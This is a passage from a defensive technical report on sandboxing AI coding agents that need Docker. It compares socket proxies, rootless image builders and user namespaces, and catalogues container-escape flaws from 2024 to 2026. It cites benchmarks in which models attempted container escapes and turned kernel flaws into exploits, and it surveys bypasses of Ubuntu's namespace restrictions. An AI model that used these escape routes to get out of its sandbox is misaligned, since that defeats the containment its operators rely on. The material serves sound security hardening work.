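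This fits the benchmark's finding that exposed services and excessive privileges are the easy cases, and it suggests that removing them is worthwhile. It is much weaker evidence that a hardened container will stop a determined agent. Each attempt had a budget of only two dollars, and when the stronger models couldn't solve a container, they gave up after trying 7 to 22 things. The hardened containers had no planted flaws, so to succeed a model would probably have had to find a new flaw or exploit one the testers had overlooked. The article mentions a Linux kernel flaw, about nine years old, that Tencent recently found with an AI system's help.

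The test therefore doesn't contradict Marchand and colleagues, who advise developers to treat Docker's ordinary isolation as insufficient by default. An agent with the socket can reach the host by sending the Docker engine a request, without having to get past the kernel as it would from a hardened container. But an agent in the hardened container can't use Docker to build images or start databases, which is why developers add the socket.

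### Filtering what reaches the socket

A socket proxy is a program that sits between the agent and the Docker engine and forwards only certain requests. It is meant to let the agent use some of Docker without full control. One widely used open-source proxy, from the company Tecnativa, sorts requests by the part of Docker they concern, such as images, networks or containers, and by default blocks requests that would change anything. This works well for a monitoring page that only needs to know which containers are running. But read access can still reveal too much, because the settings of other people's containers often include passwords.

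An agent that runs integration tests has to create containers. Docker uses the same type of request to create a harmless database container as it does to create a privileged container with the host's entire file system mounted in it, and only the options differ. A proxy that filters only by request type therefore has to allow both or refuse both.

A more careful proxy can inspect the options. It would have to refuse privileged mode, host directories, host devices, broad Linux capabilities, the host's own namespaces and any setting that turns off the usual filters. A list of forbidden options will become outdated as Docker adds more, so it is safer to list the few that are allowed and refuse everything else. The proxy must also track which containers the agent created, because a harmless-looking request to run a command could otherwise run it in somebody else's container.

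Legitimate tools make it harder to restrict the Docker socket with a proxy. Testcontainers, a library that lets tests start their own databases, normally also starts a cleanup container and shares the Docker socket with it. A strict proxy would rightly refuse this, so the developer would have to turn off the cleanup container or make an exception. If the exception gives that container the real socket, whatever runs in it can bypass the proxy.

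The proxy also has to read each request exactly as the engine does. Docker lets administrators install authorization plugins, which approve or refuse requests before the engine acts on them. In July 2024 Docker disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-41110, in which the engine could pass a request to the plugin without its body, so the plugin might approve a request it would otherwise have refused. Docker had fixed the problem in January 2019 but left the fix out of later versions until the 2024 updates.

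Cohen and colleagues found a similar weakness in rules that approve commands by name. Codex ran one Git command without asking because its name suggested it was read-only, but certain arguments made it do more. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.95.0. The researchers conclude that a rule has to account for the exact arguments, the directory, the configuration and the possible side effects. To write such a rule for Docker, someone would have to understand nearly everything the engine can do.

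SandboxEscapeBench has no task with a filtered socket, so its results don't show how well a careful proxy would contain a capable model. A proxy is easiest to trust when the agent needs only a small, fixed part of Docker and the proxy blocks the rest. If the agent has to create containers, a broker is a safer design. The broker is a service outside the sandbox that accepts a few values from the agent, such as the name of an approved database image, and uses them to write the Docker request.

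## Can images be built without root on the host?

The Docker engine usually runs as root, even when a proxy filters requests to its socket. Developers can build images without that engine by using a rootless builder, which runs as an ordinary user and has root's powers only over the files in the image. This is enough for most Dockerfiles. However, the builder still has all the permissions of the user who started it, and developers usually have to relax some of an agent's container protections to run one inside that container.

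### How an ordinary user becomes root inside

Rootless operation depends mainly on the user namespace. According to the Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*, a process that creates one starts with every Linux capability inside it and none outside. The kernel lets the process use these capabilities only on resources that belong to its user namespace. If the process then creates a mount namespace and a network namespace, both belong to its user namespace, so it can mount an overlay file system in one and configure network devices in the other. It still cannot load a kernel module, set the system clock, create a device file or mount a disk, because the kernel requires the capabilities for those operations in the initial user namespace, the one that exists when the machine starts.

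A new user namespace starts with no user numbers. It needs a mapping, a table that matches numbers inside the namespace to numbers on the host, and the kernel accepts only one mapping per namespace. Without help, an ordinary process may map only its own number. The Rootless Containers project's guide *User Namespaces* shows host user 1000 becoming user 0 this way, but explains that one number is not enough for containers that use several accounts. Many builds use several. For example, Debian's package manager normally downloads packages under its own account.

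To make more numbers available, the administrator reserves for each user a range of subordinate user numbers that belong to no real account. The kernel doesn't let an ordinary user map these directly, so a small helper program, newuidmap, does it with elevated privileges. According to shadow-utils' *NEWUIDMAP(1)* (2026), it first checks that the caller owns the process getting the mapping and that the administrator has allowed the caller every number in the range. A second helper does the same for group numbers. Rootless operation therefore needs elevated privileges only for these short programs, not for the whole builder.

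Suppose the developer is host user 1000 and the administrator has reserved 65,536 numbers starting at 100000. The usual mapping makes the developer user 0 inside the namespace and assigns the reserved numbers in order from 1. For any inside number n from 1 to 65,536:

host number = 100000 + n − 1

| User number inside | User number on the host | Who this is on the host |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 1000 | The developer |
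| 1 | 100000 | No real account |
| 33 (Debian's web-server account) | 100032 | No real account |
| 1000 | 100999 | No real account |
| 65,536 | 165535 | No real account |
| 70,000 | None | Outside the mapping |

In the fourth row, the Dockerfile gives files to user 1000. On the host's disk, those files belong to user 100999 and not to the developer, even though the developer is also user 1000. The kernel translates the number back to 1000 for processes inside the namespace, so the builder records the right owner in the finished image. The build in the last row fails because user 70,000 doesn't exist in the namespace, so the builder can't give that user a file on disk.

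Most current Linux systems automatically reserve a range of subordinate IDs when the administrator creates a user. Setup may be harder in organisations that manage accounts centrally, where Rootless Containers' *Caveats and Future work* calls it "sometimes a mess".

### What an escaped process could touch

When a process opens a file, the kernel checks the process's user ID on the host. If a build command running as root inside the namespace escapes, it therefore runs on the host as user 1000, the developer's account. It could read the developer's source code, server keys and saved cloud logins. It could also change the files that run when the developer next opens a terminal, and stop or take control of the developer's other programs and rootless containers. It could not replace system programs, read other users' private files or load code into the kernel.

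A command running as user 33 would have much less access after an escape than one running as root. On the host it would be user 100032, who owns nothing except files in the image, so it could reach only what every user of the machine can reach. But build commands usually run as root, which is the default if the Dockerfile doesn't specify another user.

Rootless operation thus protects the machine and its other users better than it protects the person who runs the builder. This is a large gain on a shared server, but on a laptop with one user, the files that matter most may be the ones that user 1000 can read. A separate account for builds, with no credentials and no unrelated projects, would remove most of this exposure. Another solution is to map root inside the namespace to a host user ID that no real user has. CERN's *Rootless container builds on Kubernetes* (2025) describes a setup in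 which Kubernetes assigns the build a user namespace with such a mapping, using a high user ID.

All of this assumes that the kernel enforces the mapping correctly, and user namespaces have had security flaws of their own.

### Layers and network connections without privilege

A rootless builder has to combine an image's layers another way if the kernel is too old to let it mount an overlay file system. BuildKit, the builder behind Docker's build command, has two alternatives, described in its *Rootless mode* document. From Linux 4.18 it can use fuse-overlayfs, a program that combines the layers outside the kernel, but a containerised builder then needs access to one extra device file. On older kernels, BuildKit copies the files.

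Networking is more awkward. A container engine running as root normally connects a container with a virtual cable, one end in the container's network namespace and the other in the host's. An ordinary user can't create the host's end. Rootless Containers' *Outgoing connections* explains that the container engines Docker and Podman usually create a virtual network device inside the container's namespace instead. A program running as the ordinary user reads packets from that device and makes the corresponding connections, as a web browser would. This is enough for a build that downloads packages, but slow.

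The components that rootless containers use in place of root can have flaws too. In *Rootless Containers*, an early review of the technique for the security company Palo Alto Networks, Sasson reported a flaw in the usual networking program, Slirp, that could crash it and cut off the container's network. Two other Slirp flaws from 2020 could have led to an escape. The LXC container system offers an alternative that uses a helper running as root to set up the virtual cable, but flaws in that helper had let users gain extra privileges. Sasson still considered rootless containers safer, because an attacker who compromises the engine doesn't get root.

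In rootless mode, build commands always share the BuildKit service's network. The project recommends giving the service its own network namespace and blocking its access to the host's local ports. Otherwise, a command in a Dockerfile could connect to any local server on the developer's machine.

### Running a builder inside the agent's container

Many agents work in containers, whose protections interfere with rootless builders. Docker's default seccomp filter blocks the system calls that create a user namespace and mount file systems, and its default AppArmor profile also forbids mounting.

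To run rootless BuildKit inside a Docker container, the developer must turn off both. BuildKit normally hides its own processes from build commands, but this requires a fresh view of the system's process information, which Docker's restrictions prevent. If the developer gives up this separation, a build command can kill any process in BuildKit's container and, depending on the seccomp settings, may be able to inspect or alter it. CERN repeats a warning that such a command can reach processes "in the host namespace", but BuildKit's documentation is more precise and limits the danger to BuildKit's container.

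Alternatively, the developer can keep the separation and remove the masks that Docker places over some sensitive kernel files. According to BuildKit's documentation, this is safe as long as BuildKit does not run as root, because the kernel then blocks dangerous changes to those files. But the masks are removed for everything in the container, including an agent running there as root, so BuildKit should have its own container.

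A simpler option is to run BuildKit's rootless image as a privileged container, which its documentation calls "almost safe for rootless". BuildKit still runs as an ordinary user in that container, but if the outer engine runs as root, any process that becomes root there has a privileged container's full power over the host.

A rootless builder may therefore still run inside a privileged container. GitLab, whose service runs automated builds, notes that rootless BuildKit works on its hosted machines without extra configuration because they run jobs in privileged mode. On customers' own machines without that mode, the build may fail with permission errors. GitLab advises customers who can't change the settings to use rootless Buildah.

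Buildah builds images without a permanent background service, and Podman uses Buildah's code for its own builds. Buildah can run in more restricted environments partly because it has a simpler isolation mode, which changes a command's root directory but doesn't start a full container for it. This mode requires fewer permissions but isolates the build command less from Buildah.

On Kubernetes, both builders can use a user namespace that the cluster provides. Kubernetes has enabled user namespace support by default since version 1.33, released in 2025. CERN ran Buildah and Podman this way as user 1000, with a storage volume and without privileged mode. Rootless BuildKit did not work in the same setup because it has to create its own user mappings. CERN instead ran ordinary BuildKit as root in a privileged container inside the user namespace. This is less risky than running a privileged container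 without a user namespace, because root in the container is only a high-numbered user on the host.

Kaniko avoids nested containers. It unpacks the base image into the container where it is running, executes each Dockerfile command there and records which files changed. According to its documentation, it needs no Docker engine. It can run in an ordinary container with the seccomp filter and AppArmor profile left on. But kaniko usually runs as root in that container, so a user namespace is still worthwhile. Nothing isolates kaniko, or any registry login it holds, from the Dockerfile's commands. Kaniko also overwrites the file system around it, so an agent can't safely run it in the agent's own container. Something else has to start a separate container for each build.

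Google, which created kaniko, archived the project in June 2025. Chainguard, a software security company that employs two of the original developers, maintains a copy with security patches but plans no major new features. It publishes only source code, so users have to build the program's image themselves or pay for one. A separate community version is more active, with its own releases and new features, according to *Upstream choice*, a note from developers who package Chainguard's version. Anyone still using Google's images would do better to switch to one of these versions or another builder, because those images no longer receive updates.

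CERN also compared the builders' speed. Every tool built two small images in under five seconds. With a scientific Python image and an internal CERN image of about 35 GB, BuildKit and Buildah, both with overlay file systems available, were faster than kaniko and used less memory. BuildKit used disk space most efficiently on the largest image. Buildah's plain copying mode was much slower, especially for big images. BuildKit ran as root inside a user namespace, so the comparison doesn't measure its rootless mode.

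| Builder | What it needs inside another container | What the developer relaxes | Where it fails or slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BuildKit, rootless | Its own container and permission to create namespaces | seccomp and AppArmor, plus process separation or the masks on kernel files | Fails where the outer container forbids new namespaces |
| BuildKit as root in a user namespace | A Kubernetes cluster that supports user namespaces | Most of the container's restrictions, but root has no authority over the host | Fails on clusters without that support |
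| Buildah or Podman | A user namespace and a storage volume | Sometimes the isolation of build commands | Slow on large images without an overlay |
| kaniko | An ordinary container of its own | Nothing outside, but build commands share the builder's container | Slow and memory-hungry on large images |

None of these builders helps with a Dockerfile whose commands need a real device or a kernel module.

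### A Dockerfile is untrusted input

Building an image can be risky, not just running it, because the builder carries out the Dockerfile's instructions. The file may come from a repository that the agent has just downloaded, or the agent may have written it after reading a malicious web page. The builder downloads the images the file names, unpacks their archives, follows links inside them, mounts directories on request and runs commands. A mistake in any of these steps can expose the host before anyone runs the finished image.

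In January 2024 the security company Snyk published four flaws of this kind under the name Leaky Vessels. One was in runc, the low-level program that Docker and many other engines use to start containers. According to Launchpad's *CVE 2024-21626*, runc accidentally left a container with a way into the host's file system, so a malicious image could read the host's files or overwrite its programs. The other three were in BuildKit, and could expose host files to a build, delete host files, or let a build step run with privileges it had not been granted. An attacker would have gained root access to the machine if the engine ran as root, but only the files and permissions of the user running it if the engine was rootless.

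Buildah and Podman had a similar series of failures that year. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-1753* describes a flaw, disclosed in March, that let a malicious build file read and change the host's entire file system. With SELinux enabled, the build could read some files but not change any. Podman's advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Podman affected by CVE-2024-1753 container escape at build time*, lists the affected users as those who run containers with root privileges.

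SELinux was less help against a flaw reported in October. BellSoft's *CVE-2024-9407* (2024) reports that Buildah failed to check one of the options for mounting a directory during a build. The flaw could expose sensitive host directories, and could also change their SELinux labels so that the build was allowed to read them. In a third case, Buildah didn't check that a build's cache directory was in the place reserved for caches. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-9675* reports that the damage is limited to files that the user running Buildah can access, which is the strongest direct evidence in this series for running it without root. A 2024 update listed by GCVE, a vulnerability database, fixed both October flaws.

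GitLab's *CVE-2024-11218* (2025) describes a flaw that let concurrent builds read or write files on the host with the permissions of the build process. The flaw was worse if that process was a Podman service running as root on behalf of ordinary users, because those users could reach files the system would otherwise have denied them. The service was then a confused deputy, like the Docker engine. Rootless Buildah, started separately by each user, would have limited a build to that user's access.

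### The runc flaws of November 2025

Three more flaws in runc show why a rootless engine is safer than a root engine that puts its containers in user namespaces. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, explains that all three could let a container write to kernel control files that runc was supposed to protect, allowing an attacker to crash the host or take it over. To exploit the flaws, an attacker had to start a container with custom mounts, but a Dockerfile can specify those. Spain's national cybersecurity institute records in *CVE-2025-52881* (INCIBE, 2025) that the developers confirmed one of the attacks with a standard Docker build.

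In two of the flaws, runc mistakenly gave the container access to the files, and the container's own process then wrote to them. A user namespace stops this if the host's root is not in its mapping, because the kernel treats the process as an ordinary user and refuses the write. In the third, CVE-2025-52881, an attacker could redirect runc's own writes. Those writes had runc's permissions, so if runc was running as root on the host, a user namespace around the container didn't restrict them. Sarai concludes that neither AppArmor nor SELinux protects against the full attack, but that a rootless engine blocks most of the harmful writes because runc doesn't have permission to make them. CNCF, the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, recommends user namespaces for all three flaws, which is broader than Sarai's analysis supports.

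Switching to another runtime did not reliably avoid the problem, since Sarai reported similar flaws in crun and youki. LXC appeared to have some as well, but its developers don't classify them as security problems. Their policy is that a container without a user namespace is fundamentally insecure.

### More recent flaws

Build tools have continued to have flaws of the same kind. In February 2026, NIST's *CVE-2026-28406* (2026) described a flaw in Chainguard's version of kaniko that could let it write files outside the intended directory when it unpacked the archive of project files for a build. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28406* (2026) adds that, if kaniko had a registry login, this could let an attacker run code in the builder's process. That code would still run inside kaniko's container, so its access to the host would depend on how the developer configured the container.

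A BuildKit flaw followed in March. BuildKit interprets a build file with a program called a frontend, and the file can name a different frontend for BuildKit to download. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-33747*, a malicious frontend could make BuildKit write files outside its storage directory. Docker's standard frontend was not affected, but an agent building an unfamiliar project may not notice that the file names another one.

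*CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026) reports a much less serious runc flaw from June. A malicious image could delete host files with one particular name or create a few fixed links in a host directory. The flaw affected Podman and the containerd engine, but not Docker. User namespaces limit the damage to host directories that the container's root user can write to. If that user maps to a host user ID with no real account, these are mostly directories that anyone can write to, but if it maps to user 1000, they include the developer's home directory.

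| Disclosed | Component | What the flaw exposed | Fixed in | Effect with a rootless builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | runc | Host files and programs | 1.1.12 | Limited to the user's access |
| January 2024 | BuildKit, three flaws | Host files, or extra privileges for a build step | 0.12.5 | Limited to the user's access |
| March 2024 | Buildah and Podman | The host's file system | Buildah 1.35.1; Podman 4.9.4 and 5.0.1 | Limited to the user's access |
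| October 2024 | Buildah, two flaws | Host directories | 2024 package updates | Limited to the user's access |
| January 2025 | Buildah | Files on the build host | 1.33.12, 1.35.5, 1.37.6 and 1.38.1 | Limited to the user's access |
| November 2025 | runc, three flaws | Kernel control files | 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 | Blocks two, and most of the third |
| February 2026 | kaniko | Files outside the build directory | 1.25.10 | Depends on kaniko's container |
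| March 2026 | BuildKit | Files outside its storage directory | 0.28.1 | Limited to the user's access |
| June 2026 | runc | A few file names and links | 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3 | Limited to directories the user can write to |

A malicious Dockerfile can misuse the access a developer gives the builder without exploiting any flaw. If its commands can read a private package token and reach the internet, they can send the token away, even in a rootless build. With kaniko, the build commands can also read the login for publishing images. It is safer to build without that login, save the finished image as a file, and have a separate program upload it, so that the credential is never in the same container as the Dockerfile's commands.

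## Do user namespaces protect the host or expose its kernel?

Rootless builders rely on user namespaces, which limit the damage that an escaped process can do. But user namespaces also let root inside the namespace perform operations in the host's kernel that other users can't, such as mounting a file system or setting up a firewall. A flaw in the code that handles those operations can give an attacker control of the whole machine. People disagree about whether the protection outweighs the added risk, partly because they have counted different kinds of flaws.

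### The case for protection

The main evidence that user namespaces protect the host comes from a 2021 study by Reeves, Tian and colleagues, *Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes*. They collected 59 flaws published between January 2016 and March 2021 in 11 container runtimes, the programs that start containers and set up their restrictions. Nine public exploits, covering 13 of the flaws, let an attacker escape from a container. In all nine, the runtime had accidentally given the container access to part of the host, such as an open file or a channel to a service running as root.

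The researchers then checked whether each exploit would still work if the container had a user namespace. Seven of the nine failed, mostly because the exposed part of the host belonged to root and the kernel treated the container's root as an ordinary user. The other two still worked because a program running as root on the host handled files the attacker controlled, much as in one of the runc flaws of November 2025.

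Nine exploits are a small sample, and the study assumed that the administrator had already dealt with misconfigurations and kernel flaws. A survey, *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), repeats the result but also describes a less favourable study, which found that 57% of 88 common vulnerabilities could breach a container with default settings, and that Linux capabilities, seccomp filters and mandatory access rules were better than namespaces at stopping attackers from gaining privileges.

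Kubernetes made its support for user namespaces stable in version 1.36, released in April 2026, ten years after the first proposal. Storage was one of the biggest obstacles. When a container's user numbers changed, Kubernetes had to change the owner of every file on the container's storage volume, which could take a long time. Since version 5.12, Linux has been able to translate the owners as it mounts the volume. Developers still have to request user namespaces for each pod, a group of containers that run together.

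Kubernetes (2026) gives two reasons for using user namespaces. The first, which rootless builders already rely on, is that an attacker who gets out of the container isn't root on the host. The second is that a container can have a powerful Linux capability, such as CAP_NET_ADMIN, over its own network only, so some containers that previously had to be fully privileged no longer do. The second reason matters more for agents that need privileges, but these capabilities also give the container access to more of the kernel's code.

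### The case that they expose the kernel

Edera, which sells hypervisor-based isolation as an alternative to ordinary containers, measured that access in *User Namespaces Are Not a Security Boundary* (2026). The company tried 40 kernel operations from an unprivileged container on Amazon's Kubernetes service. The container could reach 8 of them at first and 27 after it created a user namespace. Edera calls this "a 262% increase in attack surface", but that figure compares the 21 newly reachable operations with the original 8. The total rose by 19, or about 238%, because two of the original 8, including creating a user namespace, stopped working.

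Neither percentage measures risk. Edera chose the 40 operations, and some expose much more code than others. It also counted an operation as reachable if the request reached the relevant kernel code, even if the kernel then rejected it. That is reasonable because the code that examines a request can also have flaws.

In another of Edera's tests, the container tried to create 20 types of virtual network device, and every attempt either succeeded or reached the code for that device. In the process, the kernel automatically loaded more than 15 modules. An unprivileged container had therefore caused the host to run kernel code it hadn't been running before, in a kernel shared by every container on the machine.

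Edera also catalogued kernel flaws from 2020 to 2025 that attackers could reach through user namespaces. Its breakdown adds up to 42 flaws, 18 of which (43%) were in nf_tables, the part of the kernel that filters network packets. Edera says in one place that every flaw required user namespaces, but elsewhere that some were only substantially easier to exploit with them. The second description is safer to rely on. According to Patch Day Alert's *The Linux firewall bug your users can reach*, ransomware groups were still using one of the nf_tables flaws, CVE-2024-1086, in 2025.

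Edera sells a competing product, so data from other sources is useful. Google pays researchers who find ways to break into the Linux kernel. In *Update unprivileged_userns_restriction*, a document about AppArmor, Johansen (2023) wrote that 44% of the exploits Google saw required unprivileged user namespaces. That supports Edera's general point, although most of the exploits didn't need them. In its summary of 42 exploits, Google (2023) put more emphasis on io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, which featured in 60% of submissions. Google has still treated user namespaces as a significant weakness in its bounty rules. On one target, it offered a base reward of $21,337 and another $20,000 if the exploit worked without them.

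Tests of AI agents also provide some evidence. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 known software flaws, 193 of them in the Linux kernel, and asked them to turn each one into a working attack. GPT-5.5 succeeded with 22 of the kernel flaws and Claude Mythos Preview with 12. The study then repeated the successful tasks with the kernel loaded at a random memory address and ordinary processes barred from creating user namespaces. The totals fell to 8 and 3.

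This is encouraging, but the researchers added both defences at once, so it isn't clear how much of the decline came from restricting user namespaces. Some of the decline may also be chance, because they repeated only the tasks that had succeeded and gave each agent one attempt. With both defences on, the agents still broke into some kernels.

### Two kinds of flaw and two uses of the feature

The two sets of findings are compatible because Reeves and colleagues studied runtime flaws, while Edera counted kernel flaws. iximiuz Labs' *Are user namespaces good for your health?*, written by a training site operator with no connection to Edera, lists three main ways out of a container: a configuration mistake, a runtime flaw and a kernel flaw. User namespaces help with the first two because the escaped process usually has no special privileges on the host. They help much less with the third because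 an attacker who exploits the kernel can usually become root regardless of the container's user.

Kubernetes blurs this distinction when it includes kernel flaws among the escapes that make user namespaces worthwhile. An attacker who controls the kernel can ignore the mapping of user IDs, because the kernel enforces it.

The effect also depends on who creates the namespace. A runtime can put a container in a user namespace before the workload starts, withhold most Linux capabilities within it and stop the workload from creating more namespaces. The container then gets the protection without gaining much access to kernel code. A contributor to a mailing list run by the security project Openwall (2023) called this "a worthwhile hardening".

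A workload that can create its own user namespace has much more access, because it starts with every Linux capability inside that namespace. Edera tested this situation. Docker's default seccomp filter would have prevented it, but Kubernetes doesn't apply a filter by default, as CrowdStrike's *New Container Exploit* (2023) points out.

| Arrangement | Identity after an escape through the runtime | Access to kernel code |
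|---|---|---|
| Container started by root, with no user namespace | Usually root on the host | Limited by the container's Linux capabilities |
| Runtime creates the namespace, grants few Linux capabilities and blocks new namespaces | Ordinary user | About the same |
| Runtime creates the namespace and grants broad Linux capabilities inside it | Ordinary user | Much greater |
| Workload can create its own namespaces | Depends on the user running the container | Much greater |

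An agent that only edits code and runs simple tests can work in the second arrangement. A rootless builder usually needs the third or fourth, because it has to create namespaces or mount file systems. If the builder runs in its own container, the agent's ordinary commands don't get those permissions, but this helps less if the agent also writes the Dockerfile.

One partial solution is to keep user namespaces but disable network namespaces where possible, as recommended by Apptainer, a container system used in scientific computing. According to Apptainer's advice, reproduced in Openwall's *Disabling network namespaces* (2024), almost all the recent kernel exploits that used user namespaces also used network namespaces. A build that shares the host's network may not need a network namespace, but integration tests often do because they put several containers on a private network.

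Another contributor to the Openwall (2024) list suggested letting Linux capabilities work in top-level containers but not in namespaces nested inside them. A container could then configure its own network without passing that power on to the programs it confines. But this would probably prevent a rootless builder from working inside an agent's container, because the builder's namespaces would be nested.

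### What Copy Fail showed

The kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory, in a page cache that all the containers on a machine share. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw disclosed in April 2026, let an ordinary user change the cached copy of any file they could read. According to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), the flaw had been in Linux since 2017, and a researcher at the security company Theori found it with the help of AI. On 1 May, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned that a working exploit was already circulating.

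Copy Fail was a flaw in a part of the kernel's cryptographic code that ordinary users can reach by default. An attacker didn't need a user namespace to exploit it, so disabling user namespaces would not have prevented the attack. Copy Fail is still a useful test of how well a user namespace protects the host from a kernel flaw.

dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), a blog post by an administrator of build machines for the Linux desktop project GNOME, describes a trial of the public exploit in rootless Podman. The administrator ran it in a container inside a virtual machine, with the container's seccomp filter turned off so that a monitoring tool would work. The exploit succeeded and gave the intruder root in the container. On the host, however, that root was only user 1000, the ordinary account running Podman. The administrator concluded that the intruder couldn't change the host's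 system files, read its protected password file or interfere with host processes outside the namespace.

The next day the administrator added that containers started from the same image can share cached copies of its files, so an intruder in one container could, without escaping to the host, alter a program that another container would run. The administrator still thought rootless containers made attacks considerably harder, because the intruder would need to know which images and programs the other containers used. But GNOME was already looking into microVMs for its build jobs.

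Later reports described attacks on the host from inside Kubernetes pods. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026), a follow-up published on 19 May by the team that disclosed the flaw, describes an escape that ended with root access to the host. Averlon, a security company, reported that an unprivileged pod with standard security settings could compromise the machine it ran on. User namespaces are optional in Kubernetes and a standard pod doesn't have one, so these reports don't prove that the same attack would have worked against rootless Podman.

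The trial's first conclusion was too broad. The public exploit tried to become root, and the user namespace made that root harmless on the host. But the flaw also let an intruder change a file's contents in the page cache, which is shared memory, without permission to write to the file. Mapping the intruder to an ordinary user didn't prevent that. The fix reached the Linux 6.19 series in version 6.19.12. Averlon describes a related flaw, Dirty Frag, which also affected the page cache and became public before patches were ready.

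Other recent flaws are better evidence for Edera's argument, because their known exploits used user namespaces to reach the vulnerable code. Kernel developers fixed one, CVE-2026-23111 in nf_tables, on 5 February 2026. According to The CyberSec Guru's *CVE-2026-23111* (2026), a working exploit that can also escape from a container has been public since April. Xcitium's *One-Character Linux Kernel Bug (CVE-2026-23111) Enables Local Root Access* (2026) lists Ubuntu, Debian, Red Hat and Amazon Linux among the systems at risk. SecPod reports that the public exploit for OVSwrap, another 2026 flaw, also needs permission to create user namespaces. A third flaw, described in Calif's *A Race Within A Race*, had been in the kernel since 2005.

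| Flaw | Part of the kernel | Role of user namespaces | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) | Cryptographic interface | Not needed | Root, and escape from a Kubernetes pod |
| CVE-2026-23111 | nf_tables | Gave access to the flaw | Root, and escape from a container |
| OVSwrap (CVE-2026-64531) | Open vSwitch, a virtual network switch | Needed by the public exploit | Root |
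| CVE-2025-38617 | Packet sockets | Could supply the required Linux capability | Root, and escape from a container |
| CVE-2024-1086 | nf_tables | Gave access to the flaw | Root, and escape from a container |

### Ubuntu's attempt to restrict them

Some Linux systems have a setting that stops ordinary users from creating user namespaces. Johansen objected that this is all or nothing, so it may stop an exploit but can also break programs that depend on the feature. Ubuntu therefore uses AppArmor to restrict user namespaces program by program. Since version 24.04, released in April 2024, a program gets usable Linux capabilities in a user namespace it creates only if it has a suitable AppArmor profile.

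In March 2025 the security company Qualys published *three bypasses of Ubuntu unprivileged user namespace restrictions*. Each let an ordinary program use permissions that Ubuntu had given to approved programs. In *The Journey of Bypassing Ubuntu’s Unprivileged Namespace Restriction*, Pumpkin (2025) reported finding a similar bypass independently after a few hours of reading the code. A setting that blocks Pumpkin's bypass has been on by default since Ubuntu 25.04.

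These gaps restored the Linux capabilities only inside a namespace, so an attacker would still have needed a kernel flaw to get root on the host. Qualys pointed out that most Linux systems have no such restriction, so attackers there don't need a bypass. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, described the gaps as limits of an extra layer of defence, not as vulnerabilities, according to Slashdot's *New Ubuntu Linux Security Bypasses Require Manual Mitigations*. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* argues that the restriction still helps when AppArmor properly confines a program, or when an attacker can't use it to start a general-purpose shell. An agent with a command line already has such a shell, so for agents the restriction's effectiveness depends on which programs are approved.

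In 2026, Qualys disclosed a more serious problem, a set of nine flaws in AppArmor itself called CrackArmor. Cyberwarzone's *Qualys details nine CrackArmor flaws in AppArmor that enable root escalation* reports that these confused-deputy flaws dated from 2017 and could also let attackers bypass the restriction on user namespaces. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-23405* warns that an ordinary user could load, replace or remove AppArmor profiles, become root and possibly escape from a container. An administrator who relied on AppArmor to make user namespaces safe therefore needed the AppArmor fixes as well as those for nf_tables and other exposed parts of the kernel.

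The restriction also broke legitimate software. Garcia acknowledged in *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* that various programs inside and outside Ubuntu's collection would stop working. After the release, OMG! Ubuntu (2024) reported that some desktop programs wouldn't start and others had lost features, and quoted Canonical's warning that its set of profiles "is not (and may never be) complete". According to Ubuntu's *Cannot unshare userns in livecd*, its developers turned the restriction off in September 2025 in the version of Ubuntu that people can try without installing it, because several desktop components were failing.

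Bubblewrap, which other software uses to create sandboxes, was one of the programs that failed, so restricting user namespaces can disable sandboxes as well as block attacks. But approving Bubblewrap for every use would let any program start itself through Bubblewrap and regain the access Ubuntu had removed.

Rootless builders have the same problem. Approving only the builder is better than turning off the restriction for the whole machine, because programs that can't use the builder remain restricted. But if the agent can write the Dockerfile, approving the builder may let it reach much of the kernel code that the restriction was meant to block.

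## Can containers be run safely inside a container?

Builders such as kaniko and Buildah can make an image inside an agent's container, but an agent that also has to start containers from that image needs a container engine. To keep the agent away from the host's engine, developers can run a second engine inside the agent's container, which they call Docker-in-Docker. The agent's new containers then run inside its own, and it can't control any others. But an engine normally needs a privileged container, which lets the agent take over the host. Sysbox gets around this by giving the inner engine a supervised form of root on the host's kernel, and gVisor does so by giving it a different kernel.

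### What an inner engine needs

To start a container, an engine has to mount the container's file system, limit its resources, connect it to a network and give it a view of its own processes. Running the engine inside an ordinary container interferes with all four steps.

Docker's default seccomp filter blocks the overlay mount that combines an image's layers. Even an engine with permission to mount can fail, because the outer container's files are usually on an overlay already and Linux generally doesn't allow one overlay on top of another. KubeOpenCode's *Docker in Docker (DinD)*, a guide for a platform that runs AI agents on Kubernetes, gives two remedies. The inner engine can keep its images in memory, where a restart erases them, or on a separate storage volume.

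To limit an inner container's memory, the engine has to create a control group, but the outer container usually has read-only access to its control groups. According to Debian's *CONTAINER_INTERFACE.md*, it is acceptable to let a container change its own branch of the control-group tree if the branches above stay read-only. Caution is warranted because CSA Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* warns that attackers are exploiting an old control-group flaw, CVE-2022-0492, which can let them escape from containers on unpatched machines.

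The engine also has to create virtual network devices and firewall rules, which requires CAP_NET_ADMIN.

Finally, each inner container needs its own /proc, a directory where the kernel reports on running processes and exposes some of its settings. The outer engine hides sensitive files in the outer container's /proc by mounting something over them. According to GitHub's *GHSA-9493-H29P-RFM2* (2025), this is mainly meant to stop privileged users in containers without a user namespace from learning about the host or damaging it. A new /proc mount would expose those files, so the kernel won't let root in a user namespace create one while they are hidden.

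KubeOpenCode's guide compares three ways to run containers inside an agent's container. It reserves privileged mode for development and testing. Its rootless Docker setup still needs CAP_SYS_ADMIN and CAP_NET_ADMIN, and it requires seccomp filtering to be turned off. With Sysbox, which the guide recommends for production, the agent's container needs no extra Linux capabilities.

### How Sysbox works

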